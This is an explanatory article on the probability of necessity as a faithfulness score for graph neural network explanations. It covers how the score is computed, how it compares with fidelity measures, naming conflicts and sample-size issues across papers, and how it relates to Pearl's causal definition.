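# Probability of necessity as a faithfulness score for explanations of graph neural network predictions

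## Graph neural networks, explanation subgraphs and what faithfulness means

The probability of necessity (PN) is a score for explanations of a graph neural network's predictions. A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, and sorts either the points or the whole graph into classes. An explanation of one of its predictions usually marks a small part of the input as what mattered. To compute PN, a researcher deletes the marked part from each input, runs the network again and counts how often the predicted class changes. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced the score to work on GNNs and took its name from causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data. They wanted a way to judge explanations when nobody knows the correct one, which is the usual situation.

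### From a molecule to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. Each node also has a list of numbers called its node features. For an atom, the list can have one slot per chemical element, with a 1 in the slot for the atom's own element and a 0 in the others.

A GNN might predict that a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it can cause genetic mutations. The molecule contains a benzene ring, which has six carbon atoms, attached to a nitro group, which has one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms. Together, the ring and the nitro group form the nitrobenzene structure, which Tan and colleagues use as an example of a cause of mutagenicity.

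The network reaches its prediction by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one round into three steps. The network computes a message along each edge from the current numbers of the two nodes at its ends. For each node it then pools the incoming messages, for instance by adding or averaging them. Finally it combines the pooled message with the node's own numbers, and the result is the node's new list. If h is the list of numbers, u a node, N(u) its neighbours and l the round, a compact version reads:

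$$h_u^{(l)} = \text{update}\left(h_u^{(l-1)},\ \text{aggregate}\{h_v^{(l-1)} : v \in N(u)\}\right)$$

As a simple example, suppose the slots stand for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and pooling and updating are both plain addition. The nitrogen of the nitro group starts as (0, 1, 0). Its neighbours are one ring carbon and two oxygens, which add up to (1, 0, 2), so after one round the nitrogen holds (1, 1, 2). In the next round the ring carbon receives that list, so its own list includes information about the oxygens, two bonds away, for the first time. A trained network also multiplies the lists by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function, which makes its numbers harder to interpret, but information travels between atoms in the same way.

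Each layer of the network performs one round, so k layers let a node take in information from up to k edges away (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023, *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*). The networks Tan and colleagues set out to explain have three layers.

After the last round, a network for graph classification merges the lists of all nodes into one, often by averaging, computes from it a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The mutagenic molecule is an example, and any atom in it can affect the prediction. In node classification, the network computes class probabilities for each node separately, for example to assign a scientific paper to a field from its own words and the papers it cites. Only nodes within reach of the message passing can affect a node's prediction, so with three layers, a paper four citations away has no influence.

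### From importance scores to a subgraph

An explainer is a method that marks edges, nodes or features of one input as responsible for the prediction. These form the explanation subgraph, and the rest of the input is the complement. For the mutagenic molecule, a chemist would hope to see the nitro group and its ring in the explanation subgraph and everything else in the complement.

Many explainers first give every edge an importance score between 0 and 1. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, call these scores a soft mask, or a hard mask if they are all zeros and ones. Keeping only the edges that score above a threshold, or only the k highest-scoring edges, turns a soft mask into a hard one. Swapping the zeros and ones of a hard mask gives its complement.

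The same scores can give different explanations depending on how they are cut, and a test that deletes the marked part may treat those explanations differently. Suppose an explainer scores the bond between ring and nitrogen 0.9, the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds 0.8 and 0.7, and a ring bond 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first three, while keeping the top two leaves out a nitrogen–oxygen bond and keeping the top four adds the ring bond. A cut can also leave the marked edges in disconnected pieces, a risk of hard masks noted in *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on electricity grids. Tan and colleagues cut their own method's masks at 0.5 but fixed the size at 15 edges per molecule for two rival methods. The molecules in that test average about 33 edges, so the "small part" marked by the rival methods was nearly half the graph.

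Four of the explainers that recur in work on PN take a finished network and leave it unchanged:

- GNNExplainer, from Ying and colleagues, learns a soft mask under which the network still favours its original prediction, with a penalty on large masks.
- CF-GNNExplainer, which Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, designed for node classification, searches for the fewest edge deletions that change the predicted class.
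- Gem, from Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, measures how much the loss of each edge raises the network's error and trains a second network to produce explanations from those measurements.
- CF², which Tan and colleagues published together with the PN score, looks for a small mask that preserves the prediction when the network sees only the marked part and changes it when the marked part is gone.

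A self-explainable GNN produces its explanation as a stage of computing the prediction, instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, describe it as a pair of modules: a detector selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts from that subgraph alone. The relevant example here is GSAT. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) trains this network to predict while it learns, for each edge, a probability of keeping that edge. Miao, Liu and Li argue for joint training because explainers of finished networks depend heavily on the network they are applied to. When they repeated the training from ten random starting points, the quality of the explanations varied widely. Whether the selected subgraph really carries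 the prediction must still be tested, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that built-in interpretability is only a claim until then.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the model did with a particular input, from its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people take to be the right answer. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to graph neural networks.

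An explanation's plausibility to a chemist does not show whether it is faithful to the network. Suppose that most mutagenic molecules in the training data happened to contain chlorine, and that the network learned to look for chlorine. An explanation that marks the nitro group would satisfy a chemist but misdescribe the network, while one that marks the chlorine atom would be faithful but look like a mistake. Someone who sees only the odd-looking explanation cannot tell whether the explainer failed or the network learned a shortcut. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, tried to remove this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand, so that each follows a known rule for detecting one chemical pattern. On most of those patterns, GNNExplainer did little better than chance at ranking the relevant atoms above the others. The networks have an unusual design, and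 Matuszek and colleagues do not claim that explainers fail as often on ordinary ones.

Faithfulness matters most when someone will use the explanation as evidence for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from existing law. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and if a model made the decision, those reasons must be the factors the model used.

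People cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The same argument counts against human-written answer keys, which record what the model should have used. Longa and colleagues therefore use the term "plausibility" for the overlap between an explanation and a known pattern. However, if an explicit rule generated the labels and the network has learned that rule, an explanation that matches the rule also matches what the network uses, as Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) argue for their own benchmark in *B-XAIC Dataset*. This depends mainly on the network having learned the rule, which high accuracy supports but does not prove.

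### Why most datasets have no answer key

Even a key of this imperfect kind is rare. Tan and colleagues tried their score on five datasets, two of them artificial:

| Dataset | What it contains | What the network predicts | Known explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-Shapes | A random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached | For each node, its place in a house (top, middle, bottom) or outside one | The house |
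| Tree-Cycles | A binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached | For each node, whether it belongs to a ring | The ring |
| Mutag | 4,337 molecules | For each molecule, mutagenic or not | Only in a filtered subset |
| NCI1 | 4,110 chemical compounds | For each compound, positive or negative for cell lung cancer | None |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 scientific papers linked by citations | For each paper, one of six classes | None |

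Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles so that the attached shapes determine the labels, which means the correct explanations are known. For real data, a laboratory can establish that a compound is mutagenic, but the result applies to the whole molecule and, as *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) notes, assigns no importance to particular atoms. Lucic and colleagues knew of no real node-classification dataset with established explanations.

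Mutag shows that ground-truth explanations can be unreliable even when researchers supply them. Earlier work treated both the nitro group and the amino group (one nitrogen with two hydrogens) as the true causes of mutagenicity, and *NICE* (2026) still does. Tan and colleagues object that the amino group needs activation by enzymes to become fully mutagenic, and that the original experiments did not include that step. They accept only nitrobenzene. But they count it in only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules, fewer than one in five, and in 83 non-mutagenic molecules. They therefore kept the 448 and the 1,853 non-mutagenic molecules without nitrobenzene, and discarded the rest. Nitrobenzene predicts the label perfectly in this subset, which they call Mutag₀, because they selected the molecules that way. Proszewska and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify the true explanation with certainty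 in such data, since the measured labels may depend on subtler factors than the nitro group.

(The name causes some confusion of its own. Tan and colleagues credit the 4,337 molecules to a 1991 paper by Debnath and co-authors, whereas *NICE* attributes a set of that size, under the name Mutagenicity, to Kazius, McGuire and Bursi in 2005. The MUTAG that Proszewska and colleagues list has only about 200 graphs.)

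Network errors are another obstacle. The network that Tan and colleagues trained on NCI1 misclassified 31% of compounds, and for those, even perfect knowledge of the chemistry would not reveal what the network based its predictions on.

Removal tests don't need an answer key because they check an explanation against the network's own output. If an explanation marks certain edges as important, deleting them should change the output, and deleting the others should not. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same procedure for text, called erasure, which removes words instead of edges. These tests measure the network's response to an altered input, from which the researcher infers something about the original computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls such measures proxies, since nobody can observe the decision process directly, and different proxies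 rest on different assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues show that two accepted measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Necessary and sufficient

Removal tests on graphs come in two forms, which correspond to the logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient". Something is necessary for an outcome if the outcome doesn't happen without it, and sufficient if it brings about the outcome on its own.

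If a door has two locks with different keys, each key is necessary, because the door won't open without it, but neither is sufficient alone. The pair is both necessary and sufficient. If there is a spare pair under the doormat, the original pair is still sufficient but no longer necessary, even though those keys haven't changed.

For a GNN, the outcome is the predicted class. An explanation subgraph is necessary if deleting it changes the predicted class, and sufficient if the network predicts the same class from the subgraph alone. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of explained nodes or graphs whose explanation subgraph is necessary, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share whose subgraph is sufficient.

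A subgraph can easily be sufficient or necessary without being a useful explanation. The whole molecule is always sufficient for its own prediction, but it is useless as an explanation. In Tan and colleagues' illustration, a search for sufficiency alone returns the nitrobenzene along with stray edges from neighbouring rings. A search for necessity alone returns three edges, enough to break the structure and flip the prediction but too few to show what the structure was. Azzolin and colleagues therefore require a faithful explanation to be both sufficient and necessary, and they note that a larger subgraph tends to be more sufficient but less necessary.

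## How the probability of necessity is calculated

Calculating PN requires only the network, its inputs and the explanations. The correct labels are not needed, because the score compares the network's predictions before and after the deletion.

### From one deletion to an average

Tan and colleagues represent a graph by two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of the feature matrix X holds one node's features. An explanation is a pair of hard masks, M for A and F for X, with a 1 at every marked entry.

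Take the nitro group together with the ring carbon that holds it, and suppose that an explainer marks only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. With the atoms in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, oxygen, the deletion is:

$$A - A\odot M = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

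The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so A⊙M contains only the marked bonds. Each bond appears twice because the matrix lists it from both ends. Only the carbon–nitrogen bond remains after the subtraction. The oxygens stay in the molecule as isolated atoms and keep their features unless F marks those too.

To calculate PN, the researcher first records the class ŷ that the network predicts for the intact graph. The next step is to compute the reduced matrices A′ = A − A⊙M and X′ = X − X⊙F, run the same network on them without retraining it, and record the new class ŷ′. The graph counts as 1 if the two classes differ (a flip) and as 0 if they agree. For a set 𝒢 of explained graphs, PN is the average of these ones and zeros:

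$$PN = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}'_k \neq \hat{y}_k\right]$$

$$\hat{y}'_k = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; P_\Phi\left(c \mid A'_k,\ X'_k\right)$$

Here k indexes the explained graphs, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P_Φ(c | …) is the probability that the network Φ gives to class c, and arg max picks the class with the highest probability. In node classification, A and X cover only the target node and the neighbourhood from which message passing can reach it, and a flip is a change in the target node's predicted class.

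The denominator |𝒢| is the number of graphs (or nodes) whose predictions the researcher explained. A PN of 0.75 means that three quarters of those predictions changed after the deletions, not that three quarters of the deleted nodes or edges were necessary. The two are easiest to confuse in node classification, where nodes are both the things explained and things that a deletion can affect. Suppose a researcher explains the predicted fields of 40 papers and each explanation marks five citations. The researcher deletes 200 citations but records only 40 ones and zeros, one for each paper. If 30 papers change class, PN is 30/40. The score doesn't show which of a paper's five citations changed its class, or whether deleting one would have been enough. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposes a measure that counts deletions. It removes edges one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and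 records how many must be removed before the class changes, up to a limit of 100.

PN can only be 0 or 1 for a single explanation. The "probability" in the name is a frequency across many inputs, although Tan and colleagues took the term from a textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, which defines it causally.

### The matching score for sufficiency

PS reverses the deletion. The network receives only the marked part, A⊙M and X⊙F, and a graph counts as 1 if the class predicted from it, ŷ″, matches the original class:

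$$PS = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}''_k = \hat{y}_k\right]$$

Many explainers mark only edges. Evaluating them requires dropping the feature mask F from both formulas and leaving the features X unchanged, because keeping F would require it to be all zeros in the PN formula and all ones in the PS formula.

Tan and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which they call F_NS:

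$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. With a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but F_NS is 0.18, so a good result on one test can't make up for a poor result on the other.

The paper that introduced the formula also appears to contain a misprint. For explanations of CiteSeer predictions by node features, Tan and colleagues report a PN of 71.64%, a PS of 99.50% and an F_NS of 72.79% for GNNExplainer, but the formula gives an F_NS of 83.30% from that PN and PS. Their own method, CF², scores 83.60% on the same task, so the recalculation reduces its lead from almost 11 points to 0.3.

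### Flips compared with drops in probability

Other removal tests record how far the predicted class's probability falls, whether or not the class changes. Fidelity+ is the average of that drop. The following made-up example has five graphs and two classes, so a prediction flips when its probability falls below 0.5:

| Graph | Probability before removal | Probability after removal | Drop | Flip? | Same class from the explanation alone? |
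| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | Yes | No |

Three of the five predictions flip, so PN is 3/5. The drops add up to 1.45, which gives a Fidelity+ of 0.29. Graph 1 has the second-largest drop, 0.40, but its prediction doesn't flip because the original class had such a high probability that it is still the most probable after the drop. Graph 5 has the smallest drop, 0.07, and its prediction flips. PN therefore depends on both what the explanation marks and how close each prediction was to the boundary between classes.

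The two scores can rank explainers in opposite orders. Suppose a second explainer's deletions left the same five graphs with predicted probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.30, 0.51 and 0.51. Its Fidelity+ would be slightly higher, at 0.30, but its PN would be only 1/5.

With more classes, the size of the drop in probability is even less closely tied to whether the prediction flips, because the predicted class only needs a higher probability than every other class. CiteSeer has six classes, so the predicted class's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.30 without a flip if the other five classes had 0.14 each. A fall from 0.40 to 0.38 would flip the prediction if another class rose to 0.39.

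*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) includes a real case in which the result of comparing two explainers depends on the output measured. It compares GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, an explainer that returns a group of nodes and the edges among them. For one network trained on the Mutagenicity molecules, GNNExplainer's flip rate was 7.24 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 5.18 to 9.54), and the drop in probability differed by 0.0345. But the confidence intervals for the difference included zero when the comparison used the network's raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities, or the margin between those scores. A claim that one explainer finds more necessary subgraphs than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output measured.

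Some versions of Fidelity+ use the drop in accuracy instead of probability. If the network classified every explained graph correctly, this drop equals PN, since every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one. If it misclassified some graphs, the two can differ. Suppose the network had misclassified graph 5 in the example. Accuracy before removal would be 4/5. After removal, graphs 1 and 2 would still be right, graphs 3 and 4 would be wrong, and graph 5 would have flipped to the right answer, for an accuracy of 3/5. The drop would be 1/5, although PN would still be 3/5. The gap could be large on a dataset like NCI1, where Tan and colleagues' network made many mistakes.

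Comprehensiveness is also related to Fidelity+. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) adapted it from the evaluation of text models. For one explanation subgraph, it is the same subtraction, the probability before removal minus the probability after. Because most explainers produce soft masks, *BAGEL* repeats the removal with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the mask and averages the five drops. If those removals lowered graph 1's probability by 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.55, its comprehensiveness would be 0.23. Averaging avoids choosing one cutoff, but the result doesn't describe any single subgraph that a user might see.

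The last column of the table concerns PS, which is also 3/5, so F_NS is 0.6. Yet only graph 3 has an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient. F_NS doesn't reflect this because it combines two averages, which don't depend on whether the same graphs passed both tests. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), on explanations for time series, defines a separate score for the share of inputs that pass both, which is 1/5 in this example. It also defines "probability of necessity" differently, as the share of flips among only those inputs whose explanation is sufficient, which would be 1/3 for these graphs instead of 3/5.

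### One template for many scores

Azzolin and colleagues show that the common faithfulness scores have the same structure. Each combines a measure of how much the output changed with a set of alterations that the evaluator may make to the input. For an explanation subgraph R of a graph G, they define the degree of necessity as:

$$Nec_{d,p_C}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\left[d\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid G)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid G')\right)\right]$$

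G′ is an altered graph that still contains the whole complement of R, and p_C gives the odds of drawing each such graph. The measure d compares the class probabilities that the network assigns to G and to G′. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over draws. For sufficiency, the altered graphs keep R and change the complement. Azzolin and colleagues fit the existing scores into the template as follows:

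| Score | Estimates | Measure of output change | Allowed alterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity+ | Necessity | Absolute change in the predicted class's probability | Delete all marked edges, set all marked features to zero |
| Robust Fidelity+ | Necessity | Same | Delete a random subset of the marked edges |
| PN | Necessity | 1 if the class changes, 0 if not | Multiply marked elements by their importance scores |
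| Fidelity− | Sufficiency | Absolute change in the predicted class's probability | Delete all unmarked edges, set all unmarked features to zero |
| Robust Fidelity− | Sufficiency | Same | Delete a random subset of the unmarked edges |
| Unfaithfulness | Sufficiency | Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance-like measure between two sets of probabilities | Set all unmarked features to zero |
| PS | Sufficiency | 1 if the class stays the same, 0 if not | Multiply unmarked elements by their importance scores |

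When a deletion raises the predicted class's probability, the rise is counted as evidence of necessity because the Fidelity rows use an absolute value. With plain subtraction, it would count against the explanation.

The template's entry for PN doesn't match Tan and colleagues' formula. Their formula subtracts the mask, so a marked edge, which has a mask value of 1, is removed. Read literally, the template multiplies each edge by its importance score, which would leave an edge scored 0.9 with 90% of its weight. If soft scores replaced the hard mask, subtraction would leave that edge with 10%. Someone who implemented PN from the template could therefore get quite different numbers.

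Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing the alterations while keeping the explanation and the measure d fixed can move the score across its entire range, which is 0 to 1 when d measures whether the prediction flips. They do not show that such cases are common.

Their experiment on an artificial dataset gives some idea of the practical effect, though for sufficiency instead of necessity. They scored the explanations of three networks under two sets of alterations. The first set allowed the evaluator to swap in the complement of another graph and to remove random edges, while the second allowed the evaluator only to remove random edges from the complement. On test graphs similar to the training data, GSAT, the self-explainable network introduced earlier, scored 78 under the first set and 84 under the second. A network called LECI scored 81 and 82, so their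 ranking reversed. The reversal is weak evidence because the gaps between the networks were only two or three points, about the size of the variation across training runs, but GSAT's six-point rise is clearer.

Like PN, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) measures necessity by changes in the predicted class, but it averages over many sampled subgraphs. Its formula requires only that each sample lack some of the explanation, whereas Tan and colleagues delete the whole explanation and keep the rest of the graph.

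### One score under several names

Researchers use several names for the flip rate that Tan and colleagues call PN, and some of those names also refer to other quantities. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of nine explainers, uses the same formula but calls it "necessity". *Hakken* (2026), which predicts new links in networks of scientific facts, uses "necessity" to mean how much the predicted score falls when facts are removed from the training graph, whether or not the prediction flips.

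"Fidelity" is the easiest of these names to misread. In most work on GNNs, Fidelity+ measures the effect of removing the explanation, and Fidelity− measures the effect of keeping only the explanation. Dutta, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning*, reverse the signs and count class changes instead of measuring probabilities. Their Fidelity− is the flip rate after removal, which is the same quantity as PN, and their Fidelity+ corresponds to PS. They report a Fidelity− close to zero, which means that removing the explanation almost never changed the class, and attribute this to redundancy in the network, since several sets of edges can support the same prediction. A reader used to the common convention would take the low score as a sign of high sufficiency.

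Work on counterfactual explainers, which search for a change to the input that alters the prediction, uses other names for related measures. Lucic and colleagues evaluate CF-GNNExplainer by "fidelity", the share of nodes whose class stays the same after the edge deletions. Lower fidelity is better, and PN is one minus fidelity. Kosan and colleagues likewise prefer a low "sufficiency" for counterfactual explainers but a high one for other explainers.

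*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls the flip rate "validity" and the drop in probability "fidelity". *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses "validity" and lists "accuracy" and "correctness" as alternatives. Validity equals PN only if the explainer only deletes. In both papers, explainers can also add edges, which an explanation couldn't mark because they aren't in the original graph.

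*GNNX-BENCH* also contains a measure that resembles PN, except that Kosan and colleagues train a new network on the complements alone and compare its accuracy with the original network's. High accuracy means that the complements still contain enough evidence to learn the task. The original network may never have used that evidence, so this measure and PN can disagree even when both are correct.

### What a reported value depends on

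Even with an agreed formula, a PN score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the researcher explained. Many networks have a default class, which they predict when the input holds no evidence for any other. If a graph is in that class, deleting parts of it may be unlikely to change the prediction. Suppose the default class is non-mutagenic, and a researcher explains 50 molecules predicted mutagenic and 50 predicted non-mutagenic. If deleting the explanation changes the prediction for 45 of the first group and none of the second, PN is 0.90 for the mutagenic predictions and 0.45 for all 100.

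Some evaluations use only test graphs that the network classified correctly, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does when it compares explainers. In the five-graph example, if graph 5 were misclassified, leaving it out would lower PN from 3/5 to 2/4. PN also depends on how the researcher counts graphs for which the explainer finds no subgraph. If an explainer returns a subgraph for 60 of 100 graphs and the prediction flips for 54 of those, PN is 0.54 when the other 40 count as zeros and 0.90 when they are left out.

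Tan and colleagues state that they evaluated explanations on the test set, a fifth of each dataset, or about 460 molecules for Mutag₀. Their percentages don't fit that total. GNNExplainer's PN of 71.79% and PS of 97.44% match 28 and 38 molecules out of 39, or 56 and 76 out of 78. CF-GNNExplainer's 96.26% and 7.48% match 103 and 8 out of 107. No single total up to the size of the test set produces all four figures, so the two explainers' scores seem to come from different sets of molecules. Explaining only the mutagenic predictions would account for totals well below 460, since a fifth of the 448 mutagenic molecules is about 90, but Tan and colleagues don't describe such a restriction. The figures for CiteSeer's features fit a total of 201 papers, though a fifth of that dataset is about 660.

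PN also depends on the cutoff that turns importance scores into an explanation subgraph. Users set this cutoff themselves in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs. If a molecule's prediction flips only when both nitrogen–oxygen bonds are removed, a cutoff that marks one of them gives a PN of 0 and a cutoff that marks both gives a PN of 1, even though the importance scores are the same. On Mutag₀, CF-GNNExplainer, which determines the size of its own explanations, marked an average of 7.7 edges per explanation, about half of GNNExplainer's fixed number. Comparing their PN values therefore also compares small deletions with large ones. Reporting PN at several matched sizes would separate the effect of explanation size from the effect of which edges each method chooses.

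Finally, PN is a proportion estimated from a sample. If n is the number of explained inputs and they are independent draws from a larger population, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

$$PN \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{PN(1-PN)}{n}}$$

For a PN of 75% on 100 graphs, the 95% margin of error is about ±8.5 percentage points, and halving it would take 400 graphs. If GNNExplainer's result on Mutag₀ was calculated from 39 molecules, its margin is about ±14 points. The normal approximation behind these margins fails when PN is 0% or 100%, because it gives a margin of zero. All four explainers in Tan and colleagues' comparison reached a PN of 100% on Tree-Cycles, where most of the reported figures are consistent with a sample of 72 nodes. Even if all 72 predictions flipped, the true rate could be as low as about 96% at the 95% confidence level.

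The difference between two explainers' scores can have a smaller margin than these if both explain the same inputs. Suppose one explainer flips 80 of 100 graphs and another flips 75. If they were tested on separate samples, the difference of 5 percentage points would have a margin of about 11.6 points. If they were tested on the same graphs and disagreed on only nine, with seven flipped only by the first and two only by the second, the margin would be about 5.8 points. The published averages would be 80% and 75% in both cases, so a reader needs the results for individual graphs to work out the margin.

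In node classification, the formula usually makes PN look more certain than it is. Nodes in one graph share neighbours, so six nodes from the same ring in Tree-Cycles are closer to one observation repeated six times than to six independent observations. The formula also omits the variation from retraining the network or restarting the explainer from another random point. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* accounts for some of this by repeating its experiments with different random seeds and resampling whole seeds to compute its intervals.

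## What the score keeps from the causal concept of the same name

The causal concept behind PN concerns single events that have already happened. Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* (1999) illustrates it with leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, some of whom had high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. If an exposed child died of leukaemia, the probability of necessity is the chance that the child would have survived without the exposure.

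### What would have happened otherwise

Let X be the possible cause and Y the outcome. For a child in Utah, x stands for high exposure and x′ for its absence, y for death and y′ for survival. Pearl's definition is:

$$PN = P\left(Y_{x'} = y' \mid X = x,\ Y = y\right)$$

The facts to the right of the bar are that this child had high exposure and died. On the left, Y with the subscript x′ is the outcome the same child would have had without the exposure. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if the facts had been different.

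Pearl had practical reasons for wanting such a number. By the usual standard, a court finds for a plaintiff if the injury more probably than not would not have happened without the defendant's action, which amounts to a PN above 0.5. Epidemiologists want to know whether to attribute a case of disease to an exposure. Pearl also had in mind programs that generate explanations. A program that relied only on general tendencies would not name the shooter as the explanation for a death if the shot came from 1,000 metres away, because shots from that distance rarely hit. PN avoids this mistake because it takes the shot and the death as given.

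Necessity alone can also produce poor explanations. A fire needs oxygen as well as a struck match, so both have a PN of 1, but people name the match. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a follow-up paper also titled *Probabilities of causation*, account for this with the probability of sufficiency. It starts from a situation in which both the cause and the effect are absent, and gives the chance that adding the cause would produce the effect:

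$$PS = P\left(Y_{x} = y \mid X = x',\ Y = y'\right)$$

Oxygen is nearly always present but a lit match seldom is, so striking a match usually starts a fire, while adding oxygen rarely does.

### Why the causal version is hard to estimate

Nobody can observe the same child both with and without the exposure, so researchers must compare different children. In Pearl's figures, 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure died of leukaemia (4.3 per 10,000), compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure (2.7 per 10,000).

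Two assumptions turn these rates into a PN. Exogeneity means that exposure was unrelated to anything else that affects leukaemia, as it would be if a coin toss had decided each child's exposure. Monotonicity means that exposure never prevented a death. PN is then the excess death rate as a share of the exposed children's rate:

$$PN = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)} \approx 0.375$$

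Without monotonicity, the same data allow any PN from 0.375 to 1. If radiation saved some children, it must have killed more than the difference in rates indicates. Pearl cites the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, who thought it conceivable that radiation saves some people because doctors use it to treat cancer. PN is then what Pearl calls non-identifiable, meaning that two causal models can agree on all the data and still give different values for it.

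More data can sometimes replace an assumption. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug that may have killed a patient. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it, so the formula above gives a PN of 0.125. But among 2,000 patients who chose whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Judging by the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The non-users account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have survived without it, and PN is 1. The trial alone is misleading because PN concerns people who chose to take the drug and died, not patients in general.

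Anyone who knows the mechanism can also calculate PN, even when monotonicity fails. Pearl describes a gambler who bets on a fair coin and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Both bets win half the time, so neither past records nor a randomised experiment would show any effect of the bet. A bookmaker who paid out on every head, whatever the bet, would produce the same win rates. Suppose the gambler bets heads and wins. Under the ordinary rule, the coin must have landed heads, so a bet on tails would have lost and PN is 1. Under the bookmaker's rule, the gambler would have won anyway, so PN is 0. Monotonicity fails under the ordinary rule because switching from tails to heads can turn a win into a loss.

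### The same question about a fixed network

In the score that Tan and colleagues introduced, x means that the marked part of the graph is present, and x′ means that it has been removed. The outcome y is the class that the network originally predicted, and y′ is any other class. Pearl's condition that x and y both occurred always holds, because every explained graph contains its marked part and received its original class. The score therefore keeps the core of the causal concept, which is to start from what happened and consider what would have happened without the supposed cause. A researcher with access to the trained GNN can find this out by running it on the graph without the marked part.

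But the researcher doesn't have to estimate the counterfactual outcome, because running the network on the complement produces it. Each graph therefore scores either 0 or 1. Tian and Pearl note this limiting case when they discuss how closely a court's statistics should match the plaintiff, since a description with every relevant detail would reduce PN to zero or one. They doubt that lawmakers intended this, because courts lack the data, but a researcher studying a GNN has all of it.

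Pearl's 37.5% reflects uncertainty about an individual child whose other circumstances are unknown, whereas a graph score of 75% involves no such uncertainty because the researcher has seen which predictions flipped.

The average also covers more than one cause. Every exposed child in Utah had the same kind of exposure, but an explainer may mark a nitro group in one molecule and part of a carbon ring in the next. The resulting PN describes how the explainer performs on these graphs. To measure how necessary nitro groups are to the network, a researcher would have to delete the nitro group from every molecule that has one and that the network predicts is mutagenic. If 60 of 100 predictions flipped, the PN of nitro groups for those predictions would be 0.6, regardless of what an explainer had marked.

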